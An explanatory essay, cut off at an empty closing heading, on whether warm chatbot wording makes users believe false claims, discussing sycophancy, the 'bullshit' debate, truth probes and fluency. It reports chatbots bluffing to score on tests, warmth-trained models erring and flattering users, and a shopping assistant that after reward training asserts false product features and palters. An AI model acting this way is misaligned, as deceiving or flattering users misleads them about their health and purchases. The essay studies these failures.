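# How emotionally expressive chatbots affect users' judgements of whether they prioritise truth

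## Background: chatbots, emotional expression and trust in what they say

A chatbot is a language model that a company offers to users to talk with. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to produce likely continuations of text. Many chatbots use emotional language. They offer sympathy, say they are glad or worried, and address the user as a friend would. Researchers study whether such language changes how much users believe what a chatbot tells them, and whether training a model to write this way changes how often its answers are correct.

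Suppose a user whose father died of a heart attack asks a chatbot what to do if they have one while home alone. A neutral reply might read, "If you think you are having a heart attack, cough hard and keep coughing until help arrives." A warm reply might begin, "I'm so sorry about your dad. I hate to think of you going through that alone, so please remember this for me," and then repeat the neutral reply word for word.

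The advice is false in both. Armas (2025), in *Why 'cough CPR' doesn't work (and what to do instead)*, reports that a review for the American Heart Association's 2023 guidelines found no research on the technique. A person whose heart has stopped cannot cough, and someone having a heart attack, in which something blocks blood flow to the heart, should call an ambulance, then sit and rest. The myth may have come from hospitals, where staff sometimes coach a monitored patient to cough for a few seconds during a sudden abnormal heart rhythm, until they can treat it. Chatbots do make this mistake. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary page for a study of the same name, notes that most models call the coughing claim a hoax, but a model trained to be warmer might answer that "it's fascinating how it can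 sometimes provide relief".

The warm reply and the neutral one contain the same sentence about coughing, and the warm reply's extra words are all about the speaker. From a friend, those words would give the user some reason to trust the advice, because a friend who grieved with the user has a reason to get it right and will have to live with the result if it is wrong. The user cannot tell from the words alone whether a chatbot has anything comparable at stake.

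Emotional expression is wording that presents the chatbot as feeling something or caring about the user, whether or not the system feels anything. Warmth is how friendly and well-intentioned a speaker seems. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) lists typical ingredients of warmth: expressions of empathy, inclusive pronouns such as "we", informal phrasing and language that validates the user.

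### How a chatbot produces text and tone

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again, so the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities at each step. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model acquires these probabilities first through pre-training, in which developers adjust billions of internal numbers to reduce the model's surprisal over a vast collection of text. Surprisal is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Pre-training favours knowledge, because a model that has absorbed many facts predicts better, but developers measure its predictions against the text even where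 the text is wrong.

Even flawless text would not prevent errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved this by way of a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and erroneous ones. Any language model can serve as a sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. The rate at which the model writes errors then has a lower limit:

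error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − V/E − δ

Here V/E is the number of valid statements divided by the number of erroneous ones, and δ is a gap in the model's calibration that tends to be small after pre-training. For example, V/E is small for birthdays because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern lets a model work out a date missing from its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The coughing claim has a simpler explanation. It has circulated on social media for years, so it very probably appears in the training text of a model that learns from the web.

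To turn this predictor into a chatbot, developers place the conversation in a script with parts for a user and an assistant, and the model continues the assistant's part. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* compares the assistant to a character in a story. Pre-training teaches the model to simulate many sorts of people, and later training refines one of these characters, the assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out the evidence for this view in *The Persona Selection Model*, though Anthropic is less sure how complete an explanation it is. On this account, a chatbot would sound somewhat human even if nobody had aimed for that. Companies also aim for it, and Anthropic states that it trains its model Claude to respond warmly and empathetically.

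In the later training, or post-training, developers can train the model on curated examples of good conversations, have people rate its replies and adjust it towards those that score well, or have another model do the rating against written principles. Each method can change both what a chatbot asserts and how it sounds. Kalai and colleagues point to an incentive to bluff, which affects what chatbots assert. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average. Models that developers tune to do well on such tests therefore learn to guess rather than admit that they don't know.

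A chatbot's tone can be trained more or less separately from its other behaviour. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three small models eleven characters, including a sarcastic, a poetic and a "loving" one. For each character, they wrote about ten first-person statements. A larger model answered questions while following those statements, and the small model learned to prefer these answers to its own plain ones. The small model then trained on descriptions of itself and conversations with itself that it had written in character. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the caring, casual and sarcastic versions of one model all declined to help, each in its own manner.

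Since December 2025, ChatGPT users have been able to adjust how warm its responses are, as Engadget reported in *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes choosing more, default or less warmth as a change of "vibe" that keeps "the same capabilities".

That promise holds only in part. OpenAI's sample answers to a request for job interview tips differ in substance, since only the less warm one recommends researching the company and confirming logistics. Maiya and colleagues also tested their characters on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The loving character barely changed one model's score (45.9 to 45.4 per cent), raised another's from 43.9 to 46.6, and lowered the third's from 54.7 to 47.4. Warmth cannot fully explain that fall, because a candid character that "tells hard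 truths" lowered the same model's score nearly as far, to 47.9. These results show that developers can sometimes change a model's tone substantially with little effect on its accuracy, but not always.

### Four things a user may judge

A user who reads the warm reply about coughing may form a view on whether the speaker is human, whether it has feelings, whether it aims at truth, and whether this particular claim is true. People easily confuse these questions because the answers tend to go together in ordinary conversation, but with a chatbot, one answer is not a reliable guide to the others.

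The speaker in the example is not human, and most chatbot users know that. It is harder to tell whether it has feelings, but "I hate to think of you going through that alone" is poor evidence, because training for warmth would produce the sentence either way. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether it aims at truth. The claim about coughing is false, and the user's safety depends on this judgement rather than the other three.

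A user who knows that a chatbot is a machine without feelings may still believe its wrong advice about the heart, because they treat it as a sort of medical encyclopaedia. Another user may feel, perhaps mistakenly, that the chatbot truly cares, but rightly dismiss the same advice because they remember a first-aid course. Suspicion does not guarantee a good outcome either, since someone who assumes that chatbots have no concern for truth might also ignore a correct instruction to call an ambulance.

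Anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to something that is not human, can therefore affect any of the first three judgements without affecting the fourth. People who anthropomorphise a chatbot need not be mistaken about what it is. In *When Human-AI Interactions Become Parasocial*, Maeda and Quan-Haase (2024) observe that people may treat a chatbot as a person out of politeness or playfulness, or because they are immersed in the exchange and have suspended disbelief. They worry that friendly design draws attention away from whether the content is true and towards whether the speaker seems trustworthy.

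Dohnány and colleagues cite an experiment on general knowledge questions in which users' views of a chatbot's intelligence predicted changes in their answers better than their views of its consciousness did. If this result holds more widely, whether users believe a chatbot's claims may depend less on whether they think it has feelings than on whether they think it is knowledgeable.

### Trust, acceptance, overreliance and sycophancy

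Trust is a user's stated willingness to rely on a source, and researchers usually measure it with ratings. Maeda and Quan-Haase distinguish cognitive trust, which comes from a sense that the source is competent, from affective trust, which is a feeling of safety or dependability. The warm reply about coughing appeals mainly to affective trust. Acceptance is distinct from trust and means coming to believe a claim or adopting the chatbot's answer as one's own. Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer.

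A high trust rating does not show that anyone believed a false claim. Imagine that 100 people read the neutral advice about coughing and another 100 read the warm version. The neutral group rates the chatbot's trustworthiness at 4 out of 7, and the warm group rates it at 5. In each group, 30 people say they would try coughing through a heart attack. In this invented case, warmth raised trust but did not affect how many people accepted the claim. The opposite pattern is just as possible, since a person who gives a chatbot a low trust rating may still follow its advice because they lack the time or knowledge to check it.

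Ratings of warmth and trust can also overlap. Ibrahim and colleagues define a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer positive intent, and they count signalling trustworthiness as part of that. If a warm chatbot then scores higher on trust, some of the increase may come from measuring the same pleasant impression twice.

To measure whether users accept a claim, researchers have to ask about the claim itself, preferably before and after the conversation, or record the user's final answer. To measure overreliance, they need to test users with both right and wrong answers from the chatbot. Users who follow a warm chatbot more often on both kinds of answer have become more willing to follow it in general. It is a worse problem if they follow it more often only when it is wrong, because the warmth has damaged their ability to tell good answers from bad.

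Unlike the other three terms, sycophancy describes the model, specifically its tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues test for it by adding a mistaken belief to a question. For example, a user asks for the capital of France and adds that it is probably London. Dohnány and colleagues attribute the tendency partly to the people who rate replies during training, because they like to see their own views confirmed and reward the model for doing so. Sycophancy and warmth are separable, at least in principle. A curt "Yes, that is correct" to a user who believes coughing will help is sycophantic without being warm. A chatbot could also express sympathy about the father and then explain that coughing will not help.

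### Two routes to a false belief

Emotional expression can leave users with more false beliefs in two ways, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

One effect is on the user, who judges the same answer differently because of its wording, as in the example. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study of this kind by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, who found that the more conversational a chatbot was, the more users trusted it, even when it gave them misinformation. The article reports how much users trusted the chatbot, but not how many of them came to believe what they read.

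Training a chatbot to sound warmer may also make its answers less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and instructed a language model to rewrite each one in a warmer style while preserving its meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies, all from 2024 and well behind the best now available. On questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine, the warm versions gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.43 percentage points on average.

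The effects compound, because a user ends up with a false belief from a chatbot only if it gives a wrong answer and the user accepts it. If a chatbot is wrong on 20 per cent of questions and users accept half of its wrong answers, 10 per cent of questions end in a false belief. If warm wording raises acceptance of wrong answers to 60 per cent, the figure becomes 12 per cent. If warmth training instead raises the error rate to 27 per cent, it becomes 13.5 per cent. With both changes, it becomes 16.2 per cent. These figures are illustrative, apart from the rise in errors, which is close to the average that Ibrahim and colleagues measured. The effect on acceptance has to be measured in experiments on people.

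## Whether a chatbot has any stake in the truth of what it says

A friend who gives advice about heart attacks has a stake in the truth in two senses: they bear a cost if the advice is wrong, and they care whether it is. To judge a chatbot correctly, a user would have to know which of these claims are true of it:

- The chatbot bears no cost when it is wrong.
- The chatbot has no concern for truth.
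- The chatbot's answers do not track the truth. (Answers track the truth on a subject if the chatbot asserts things more often when they are so than when they are not.)

The claim that a chatbot loses nothing by being wrong is the easiest to settle. If the user follows its advice to cough through a heart attack and dies, the company may lose customers or a lawsuit, and developers may train the next version to avoid the mistake, but the character that wrote "I hate to think of you going through that alone" loses nothing. Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot is concerned with the truth. Testing can show how often its answers are true, and the results differ between systems and subjects.

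A source of information can be reliable without having anything to lose or any interest in the truth. A thermometer has neither, but its readings are dependable because the liquid inside expands by a regular amount as it warms, and because a manufacturer, who does have something to lose, marked the scale correctly. Having a stake also does not guarantee accuracy. A devoted friend who read about cough CPR on social media has every reason to get the advice right and still gets it wrong.

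A user who learns that a chatbot has no stake in the truth still has to find out whether its answers are reliable. A thermometer stuck at 37 degrees has no stake in the truth either, and its readings are unreliable.

### Liars and bullshitters

Much of the debate about chatbots and truth draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose essay *On Bullshit* (1986) distinguished bullshit from lying. A liar has to attend to what they believe is true in order to hide it, whereas a bullshitter says whatever suits their purpose, regardless of whether it is true. What they say may therefore happen to be true. *The BS-Meter* (2024), a paper on detecting sloppy language, quotes Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as "indifference to how things really are". Frankfurt adds, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, that the bullshitter need not deceive anyone about the facts but does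 try to deceive people about "his enterprise", meaning what he is doing by speaking.

Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, describes a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful. The politician neither knows nor cares whether this is true, and does not mind whether the audience believes it, as long as they think the sentiment is sincere. Similarly, someone who recommends coughing during a heart attack because it sounds comforting, without considering whether it works, is bullshitting, whereas someone who recommends it knowing that it is useless is lying.

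Whether a speaker is lying or is indifferent to the truth affects what a listener can learn. Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, imagines a friend who always claims to have slept less than he did. If he says three hours, a listener who knows this habit can infer that he slept for more than three. If a second friend has no idea how long he slept and says three because it sounds low, the listener learns nothing about how long he slept. Landes thinks chatbots are like the second friend, and recommends using them only for things users can check themselves, such as whether a piece of code runs.

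### The argument that chatbots are bullshitters

In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater make the best-known case that a chatbot has no stake in the truth of what it says. They object to calling a chatbot's errors "hallucinations" because the word suggests that a system which normally perceives the world has briefly misperceived it. They argue that a chatbot writes true and false sentences by the same process, which involves no concern for whether they are true.

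"ChatGPT is bullshit" defines bullshit broadly, as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. Hard bullshit also involves an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, and soft bullshit does not. If a chatbot has no intentions, it does not intend to convey the truth, so it is indifferent to it. If it does have intentions, its design is the best guide to them, and according to the paper, developers designed it to produce convincing, human-like text. True sentences are often likely continuations, so the chatbot will be right more often than chance, but so will a good human bullshitter. The paper concludes that the chatbot produces at least soft bullshit in either case. The term applies to a chatbot and not to a rock, which is also indifferent to truth, because a chatbot answers questions with sentences that look like statements of fact.

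Hicks and colleagues are more tentative about hard bullshit. If a system's function can stand in for an intention, then a chatbot that functions to seem like an ordinary conversational partner in effect misleads people about what is going on. Emotional expression makes this charge easier to support, because the warm reply about coughing presents the chatbot as someone who worries about the user. The charge of soft bullshit applies equally to the warm and neutral replies.

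The argument's account of design is weak because developers also reward correct answers in post-training, so chatbots are not designed only to sound convincing. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that they have no concern for truth. Hicks and colleagues grant that they do better than chance, and so allow that the chatbots' answers track the truth to some extent.

### Replies to the argument

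Fisher doubts that a mindless system can be indifferent to truth. Wind in the trees may sound like "shhh", but nobody has said anything, and a language model without intentions may not be a speaker either. Calling it a bullshitter would then anthropomorphise it, even though the word is an insult. To avoid assuming a mind, she defines "mindless bullshitting" as making a claim in response to a factual question without first assessing whether the claim is true or false.

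On this definition, a chatbot can stop bullshitting. In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT about the time John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond. It described a garden party in the summer of 1992 and Major's good-natured smile as he climbed out. Fisher had no reason to think any of this had happened. A month later ChatGPT replied that no such incident was on record. It had probably not started checking its answers, since other users could still get false stories. But Fisher argues that a chatbot that did check, for instance by comparing a draft with online sources or passing a calculation to separate software, would no longer be bullshitting. Hicks and colleagues disagree, because they think a chatbot that consults a database merely uses the results to make its text more convincing.

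Fisher's test is about procedure, so a chatbot could pass it and still be unreliable. She accepts that the sources it checks need not be good and its answers need not be true. A chatbot that looked up cough CPR on a website that recommends it would not be bullshitting, but its advice would be just as dangerous.

Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, replies that bullshit in Frankfurt's sense requires an ulterior motive. An actor rehearsing a script is indifferent to whether the lines are true, but is hardly bullshitting. Routledge also denies that chatbots are indifferent to truth, and compares them to a compass, which responds only to the Earth's magnetic field but helps people find north. Likewise, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" completes a true sentence. The compass, like the thermometer, shows that a device can track the truth without caring about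 it, so this part of the reply leaves much of the original argument unanswered. As Routledge says, how well a chatbot tracks the truth depends on its training data and later tuning.

Another reply would set aside the speaker's attitude. In *Output first*, Wyatt describes an objection by the philosophers David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan, who argue that models tuned for correctness appear to track the truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it. They would apply the word "bullshit" to particular outputs. Wyatt contrasts a chatbot that invents five journal articles with one that finds real flaws in a draft paper. Hicks and colleagues would have to call both outputs bullshit. Wyatt would reserve the word for a statement that someone offers as a contribution to an inquiry but that does not further it.

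Wyatt also retells a case from the philosopher Florian Cova, in which a waiter describes a dish as "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence" and then brings sardines in oil. The name is bullshit, but it still tracks the truth, because an experienced diner could work out roughly what was coming. Whether something is bullshit is therefore partly separate from whether it is informative. Judging outputs serves users better than judging attitudes, because the coughing advice fails the user's inquiry whether it comes from a chatbot or a loving friend.

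Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, goes further than these critics by treating chatbot talk as make-believe, but still compares learning from it to learning from scientific instruments.

### Honesty training and internal representations

One difficulty for the view that chatbots have no concern for truth is that developers train them to be honest. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) presents a document that explains how the company wants its Claude models to act, including being honest, and that it uses to train them. The models may fall short of what the company wants, but the document undercuts the idea that a chatbot's makers aim only to produce convincing text.

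Whether such training could give a model concern for truth depends on what "concern" means. If it means a stable tendency to prefer true statements to false ones, even when a false one would please the user more, training could in principle produce it and researchers could test for it. If concern requires feelings, no test of a chatbot's answers can show whether the chatbot has it.

The other difficulty is that language models hold internal representations that separate true statements from false ones. As a model processes a statement, it computes thousands of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. Researchers can fit a weighted sum of these activations, called a truth probe, that is high for statements they know to be true and low for those they know to be false. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) cites Samuel Marks and Max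 Tegmark's finding that large models represent truth as roughly a single direction in the space of these activations. It also cites Li and colleagues (2023), who made models answer more truthfully by shifting activations along such a direction, which suggests that the representation helps determine what a model writes.

A representation of truth is not the same as concern for it, since a liar also needs to represent the truth. But such a representation is hard to reconcile with Hicks and colleagues' claim that developers did not design these models to represent the world at all, unless training produced it without anyone designing it. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that a probe may detect something merely related to truth, such as how coherent a statement is or how likely it is to appear in text.

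### Whether models believe what they say in character

If a chatbot is a character that a language model plays, the character might assert one thing while the model represents another as true. Sturgeon and colleagues tested this with 15 historical characters, ten of them real people such as Darwin and five general types from a period. For each character, they collected 120 false statements that the character would have believed. Darwin's included the claim that light waves travel through the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists thought filled space. The researchers put models into character in several ways, from a simple instruction to further training, and checked that the models played their parts. With an instruction alone, the main model, Llama 3.3 70B, gave the character's name, birthplace and other details every time.

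The researchers then set the probe's scale so that 0 was the average score for false statements and 1 the average for true ones, and measured how far training moved the scores of the character's false beliefs towards 1. They also presented each claim as the model's own statement, challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded whether the model stood by the claim. In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim, to see whether the model would use the claim in its reasoning. The results for Llama 3.3 70B follow.

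| Training | Shift towards "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 sample answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Training that causes emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples begins to behave badly in many other situations. The figures for it come from different false statements, such as denials of historical atrocities, so they are only roughly comparable with the other figures.

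Sample answers mostly changed what the model said. It could speak as Darwin while its internal scores barely moved, and it usually gave up Darwin's errors when challenged. Role-play did have some effect on these scores. Under instructions and sample answers, the probe consistently rated false claims the character would have accepted above false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Open Character Training, the method Maiya and colleagues used to give models "loving" and sarcastic characters, changed the model more deeply, especially its behaviour. But the historical characters held false beliefs, which a loving character need not, so the result does not show that training for warmth distorts what a model represents as true.

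The finding means that users cannot reliably judge from a chatbot's sincere manner even whether the model represents a claim as true. A chatbot playing a sympathetic character could recommend coughing even though a probe of the underlying model marks the claim as false, or because the model represents the claim as true, and the two replies might read exactly alike.

### Measuring indifference to truth

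The gap between what a model represents and what it asserts can itself be measured. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned Frankfurt's idea into a number that they call the Bullshit Index:

BI = 1 − |*r*|

Here *r* is the correlation, across many statements, between the probability the model assigns to a statement being true and whether the model asserts it. The researchers obtained the probabilities by asking the model about each statement in a multiple-choice question, so "belief" here means one kind of answer, which they compared with another kind, the model's assertions.

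Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, as an honest speaker would, *r* is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it does the opposite, as a liar would, *r* is −0.99 and the index is again 0.01, because its claims still follow its beliefs, but in reverse. If it asserts the first and third and denies the others, *r* is only 0.14 and the index is 0.86, which fits Frankfurt's bullshitter. An honest mistake need not raise the index, because a model that asserts a falsehood it rates as probable is still making a claim that matches its beliefs.

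Liang and colleagues applied the index to small Llama models in a simulated shop. A shopper who could see only the products' prices asked the assistant for a product with a certain feature. The researchers gave the assistant information that the cheapest product had the feature, information that it didn't, or no information either way. They compared each model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of post-training that relies on people's ratings. Here the training rewarded the shopper's immediate satisfaction.

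Before this training, one model claimed that the product had the feature in 11.8 per cent of cases where its information showed otherwise, and in 20.9 per cent of cases where it had no information. Afterwards, the figures were 67.9 and 84.5 per cent. The index rose by 0.285. The researchers conclude that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the facts, more than confused about them. During the same training, the share of replies that received a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80 per cent.

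The study tested small models that were already old when it appeared, and developers can train for more than immediate satisfaction. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how indifferent current chatbots are to the truth. They do show that indifference comes in degrees and that training can increase it, which is a reason not to treat it as a fixed property of every language model.

Liang and colleagues also looked at which kinds of language led shoppers to make worse choices. Flowery wording with no substance had no significant effect, before or after training. The harm came mainly from unsupported claims and from paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns while omitting its risks. Paltering became almost twice as harmful after training. These comparisons are rough because human raters agreed poorly on which replies contained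 each kind of language, but they suggest that a chatbot can mislead even in a plain tone by including some facts and leaving out others.

### How often current models guess

Chatbots differ widely in how well their answers track the truth, although none of them bears the consequences of its mistakes. The lack of a stake therefore does not determine how well they do. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, on which a model can decline to answer. The firm calculates how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, out of all the questions it does not answer correctly. This rate is high for some leading models and much lower for others.

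The rate affects how far a user can rely on an answer once the chatbot has given one. If a model answers a share *k* of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on a share *g* of the rest, the proportion of its answers that are right is

*k* / (*k* + *g*(1 − *k*))

Two models might each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If the first has a guessing rate of 60 per cent, it answers 24 of the remaining 40 wrongly, so about 71 per cent of the answers it gives are right. If the second has a guessing rate of 5 per cent, it gives only two wrong answers, and about 97 per cent of its answers are right. The guessing rate alone does not rank models, because they also differ in how much they know and a model could reach a rate of zero by refusing every question. Even so, a gap this wide would matter to users, and they could not detect it from how sympathetic a reply sounds.

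### When tone counts as evidence

A user can therefore judge a chatbot's answer well without settling whether machines care about truth. What they need to avoid is taking its tone as evidence that the answer is reliable. Tone would be evidence only if it went with right answers more often than with wrong ones. In terms of odds:

odds of being right, given the tone = odds beforehand × (probability of the tone if right ÷ probability of the tone if wrong)

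Suppose a chatbot is right about first aid four times out of five, so the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1. If its developers have trained it to open every reply with sympathy, the sympathy is equally probable whether the answer is right or wrong, so the odds remain 4 to 1. A friend's sympathy may raise the odds, because a friend who is worried enough to sound worried may also have taken the trouble to check. For someone choosing between chatbots, sympathy may even lower the odds slightly, because Ibrahim and colleagues found that models trained to be warm made more errors than the originals.

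By this standard, a user makes a mistake if the words "I'm so sorry about your dad" make them more confident in the advice that follows, even if the advice happens to be right.

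## How fluent text and storytelling make claims seem true

Without its sympathetic opening, the reply that recommends coughing through a heart attack is still easy to read. It is a single sentence of mostly short words that gives a clear instruction without hedging. A reader may take this ease as a sign that the advice is sound, even though the chatbot has expressed no feeling. A vivid story about someone who survived by coughing could have a similar effect. Researchers therefore have to separate fluency and storytelling from emotional expression, or they may attribute to warmth an effect that any well-written answer would have.

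### Why easy reading feels like truth

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in a message. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) notes that simple words, large type and strong contrast all increase fluency, and that people find a message more credible the more easily they process it. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) describes the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as truer if they have met it before, whether or not it is true, because familiarity makes it easier to process. The claim about coughing is short and many people have already seen it on social media, so it has both advantages.

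Relying on fluency can be reasonable when people do the writing. Someone who understands a subject can often explain it plainly, and a good editor corrects facts as well as prose. As an invented example, suppose that 80 per cent of accurate first-aid pages are well written, but only 40 per cent of inaccurate ones are. Good writing then doubles the odds that a page is right, for example from 4:1 to 8:1. But a language model can complete a sentence as smoothly with a wrong date as with the right one. If a chatbot writes 99 per cent of both its accurate and inaccurate answers well, good writing leaves the odds at 4:1, just as routine sympathy does.

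Users do not seem to allow for this fully. A study by Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers, and that adding phrases expressing uncertainty can help them judge it better (UC Irvine, 2025). Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) observes that using a chatbot still encourages people to assume that polished answers are correct. Even people who write about AI make this mistake. The New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality. Fluency may explain part of this overestimation, but so might a general belief that computers are accurate.

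### The same text as a chat, a recording and an encyclopaedia entry

Anderl and colleagues tested whether people judge a text differently when it seems to come from a chatbot. In two experiments, 1,222 people read or heard short answers to general knowledge questions, such as what to do if you meet a wolf or how many people died when the Titanic sank. One group read the answers as encyclopaedia entries, another watched a video of a chatbot typing them out, and a third listened to a voice assistant. The sources appeared to be Wikipedia, ChatGPT and Alexa, but some participants in the second experiment got versions without a brand name.

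All three groups received the same wording. Half of the answers were correct, and the researchers planted errors in the rest. Some of these errors were contradictions, which a careful reader could catch without knowing the subject. In the answer about wolves, for instance, the advice to make loud noises was correct, but the reason given was that this would help the person go unnoticed.

Participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each answer was. In both experiments, they rated the two conversational formats (voice assistant and typed chat), taken together, higher than the encyclopaedia. Participants did not have to point out errors, so the researchers measured error detection indirectly, by the gap between the ratings of correct and faulty answers. This gap was smaller for the voice assistant than for the encyclopaedia in both experiments, but for the typed chat it was significantly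 smaller only in the second. The evidence that a conversational format makes errors harder to notice is therefore stronger for speech than for text. Brand names made no significant difference.

Processing fluency cannot explain why participants rated the conversational formats as more credible. They found the typed chat about as easy to follow as the encyclopaedia, and the voice assistant harder. Participants who found the answers easier to follow did tend to rate them as more credible, but that would have favoured the encyclopaedia over the voice assistant. The chat and the voice assistant scored higher on social presence (the feeling of dealing with an intelligent being), which was also associated with higher credibility ratings. These correlations do not establish that social presence caused the higher ratings. Participants only watched or listened to someone else's exchange, and Anderl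 and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger in real conversation.

The same participants found the encyclopaedia's answers the least credible, even though they said they trusted online encyclopaedias more than chatbots or voice assistants in general. Asking them only about trust would therefore have given a misleading picture of which answers they found most credible.

Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero found a clearer effect for text. Their 405 Polish-speaking participants, most of them women, read two true and two false health claims. One false claim promoted drinking urine as a treatment, and the other denied that most people with high blood pressure need medication. Each participant saw all four claims as online articles, ChatGPT conversations or forum posts, and rated their credibility from 1 to 5.

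| Format | True claims | False claims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.99 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

Format made no significant difference to how credible people found the true claims, but they found the false ones more credible in a ChatGPT conversation than in an article, and even more credible in a forum post. The effect is therefore not specific to AI. Frequent chatbot users were no better or worse than others at judging the ChatGPT version. The conversational format may not fully explain the effect, because the forum post carried a username that suggested health expertise and the article included a photograph.

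Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero suggest that a chatbot's fluent language can mask its mistakes. Neither their experiment nor those by Anderl and colleagues can confirm this, because they matched the texts as closely as possible across formats. The studies tested how people respond to a conversation. To test fluency, researchers would have to give people the same claims in smooth and clumsy wording.

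### Confidence that people attribute to machines

The reply about coughing sounds confident, but people may also see confidence in a machine that has expressed none. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments on this. In the first, 113 participants watched an agent decide which of two grainy images contained a faint striped pattern, then estimated its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. They believed they were watching another person in some rounds and a robot in others, but the researchers had generated both sets of choices in the same way. On average, participants put the robot's confidence at 54 and the person's at 46.

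The gap was smaller, at 63 to 59, when the agents judged which of two countries had the larger population. When they judged the emotions on people's faces, there was no overall difference. Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people attribute more confidence to machines on tasks they expect machines to do well. To test this, they showed participants two algorithms, one of which made more mistakes, and then made the two equally accurate. Participants still attributed slightly more confidence to the one that had done better earlier, by 59 to 55. Expecting a system to be accurate is therefore at least part of why people think it is confident.

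In another experiment, participants looked for the striped pattern themselves and then received advice. When the advice contradicted them, they changed their answer about 30 per cent of the time, and more often if the label led them to think the advice came from an algorithm.

The study's participants read no chatbot prose, although HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* covered it under a headline about "smooth-talking AI". The experiments are evidence about what people expect of machines, and do not show how much a confident tone would add. Participants took faster answers as a sign of confidence, and this result may well apply to chatbots. Speed is often a fair guide to confidence in people, but a chatbot's speed also depends on its hardware and on how much text it has to generate.

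### Absorption in a story

Narrative transportation is absorption in a story. The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock set out the idea in *The role of transportation in the persuasiveness of public narratives* (2000), describing it as a combination of attention, mental imagery and feeling. A reader caught up in what happens to a character has less attention to spare for thinking of objections. In one of Green and Brock's experiments, the more absorbed readers picked out fewer "false notes" in a story. Presenting a story as fact or as fiction generally made little difference to how much it absorbed readers or changed their beliefs.

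A chatbot telling a story about coughing might write, "He was locking up the shop when the pain started. He remembered to cough, and he kept coughing until he saw the ambulance lights." The chatbot never states that coughing works, so readers draw that conclusion themselves and may be less inclined to question it than a claim stated outright. They would also have to interrupt the story to ask whether the shopkeeper's heart had stopped, or whether he would have survived anyway.

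When a friend tells such a story, they usually believe it happened. One survivor is some evidence that coughing works, though weak. A language model can produce the shopkeeper, the pain and the ambulance lights even if nothing of the kind happened. These details, like the garden party in ChatGPT's story about John Major, make a story easier to picture, and in a person's account they might suggest that the speaker was there.

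Storytelling can therefore add to the effect of emotional expression, but the two are distinct. A chatbot can tell the shopkeeper's story without expressing emotion, or say that it is worried about the user without telling a story.

### False memories from small errors

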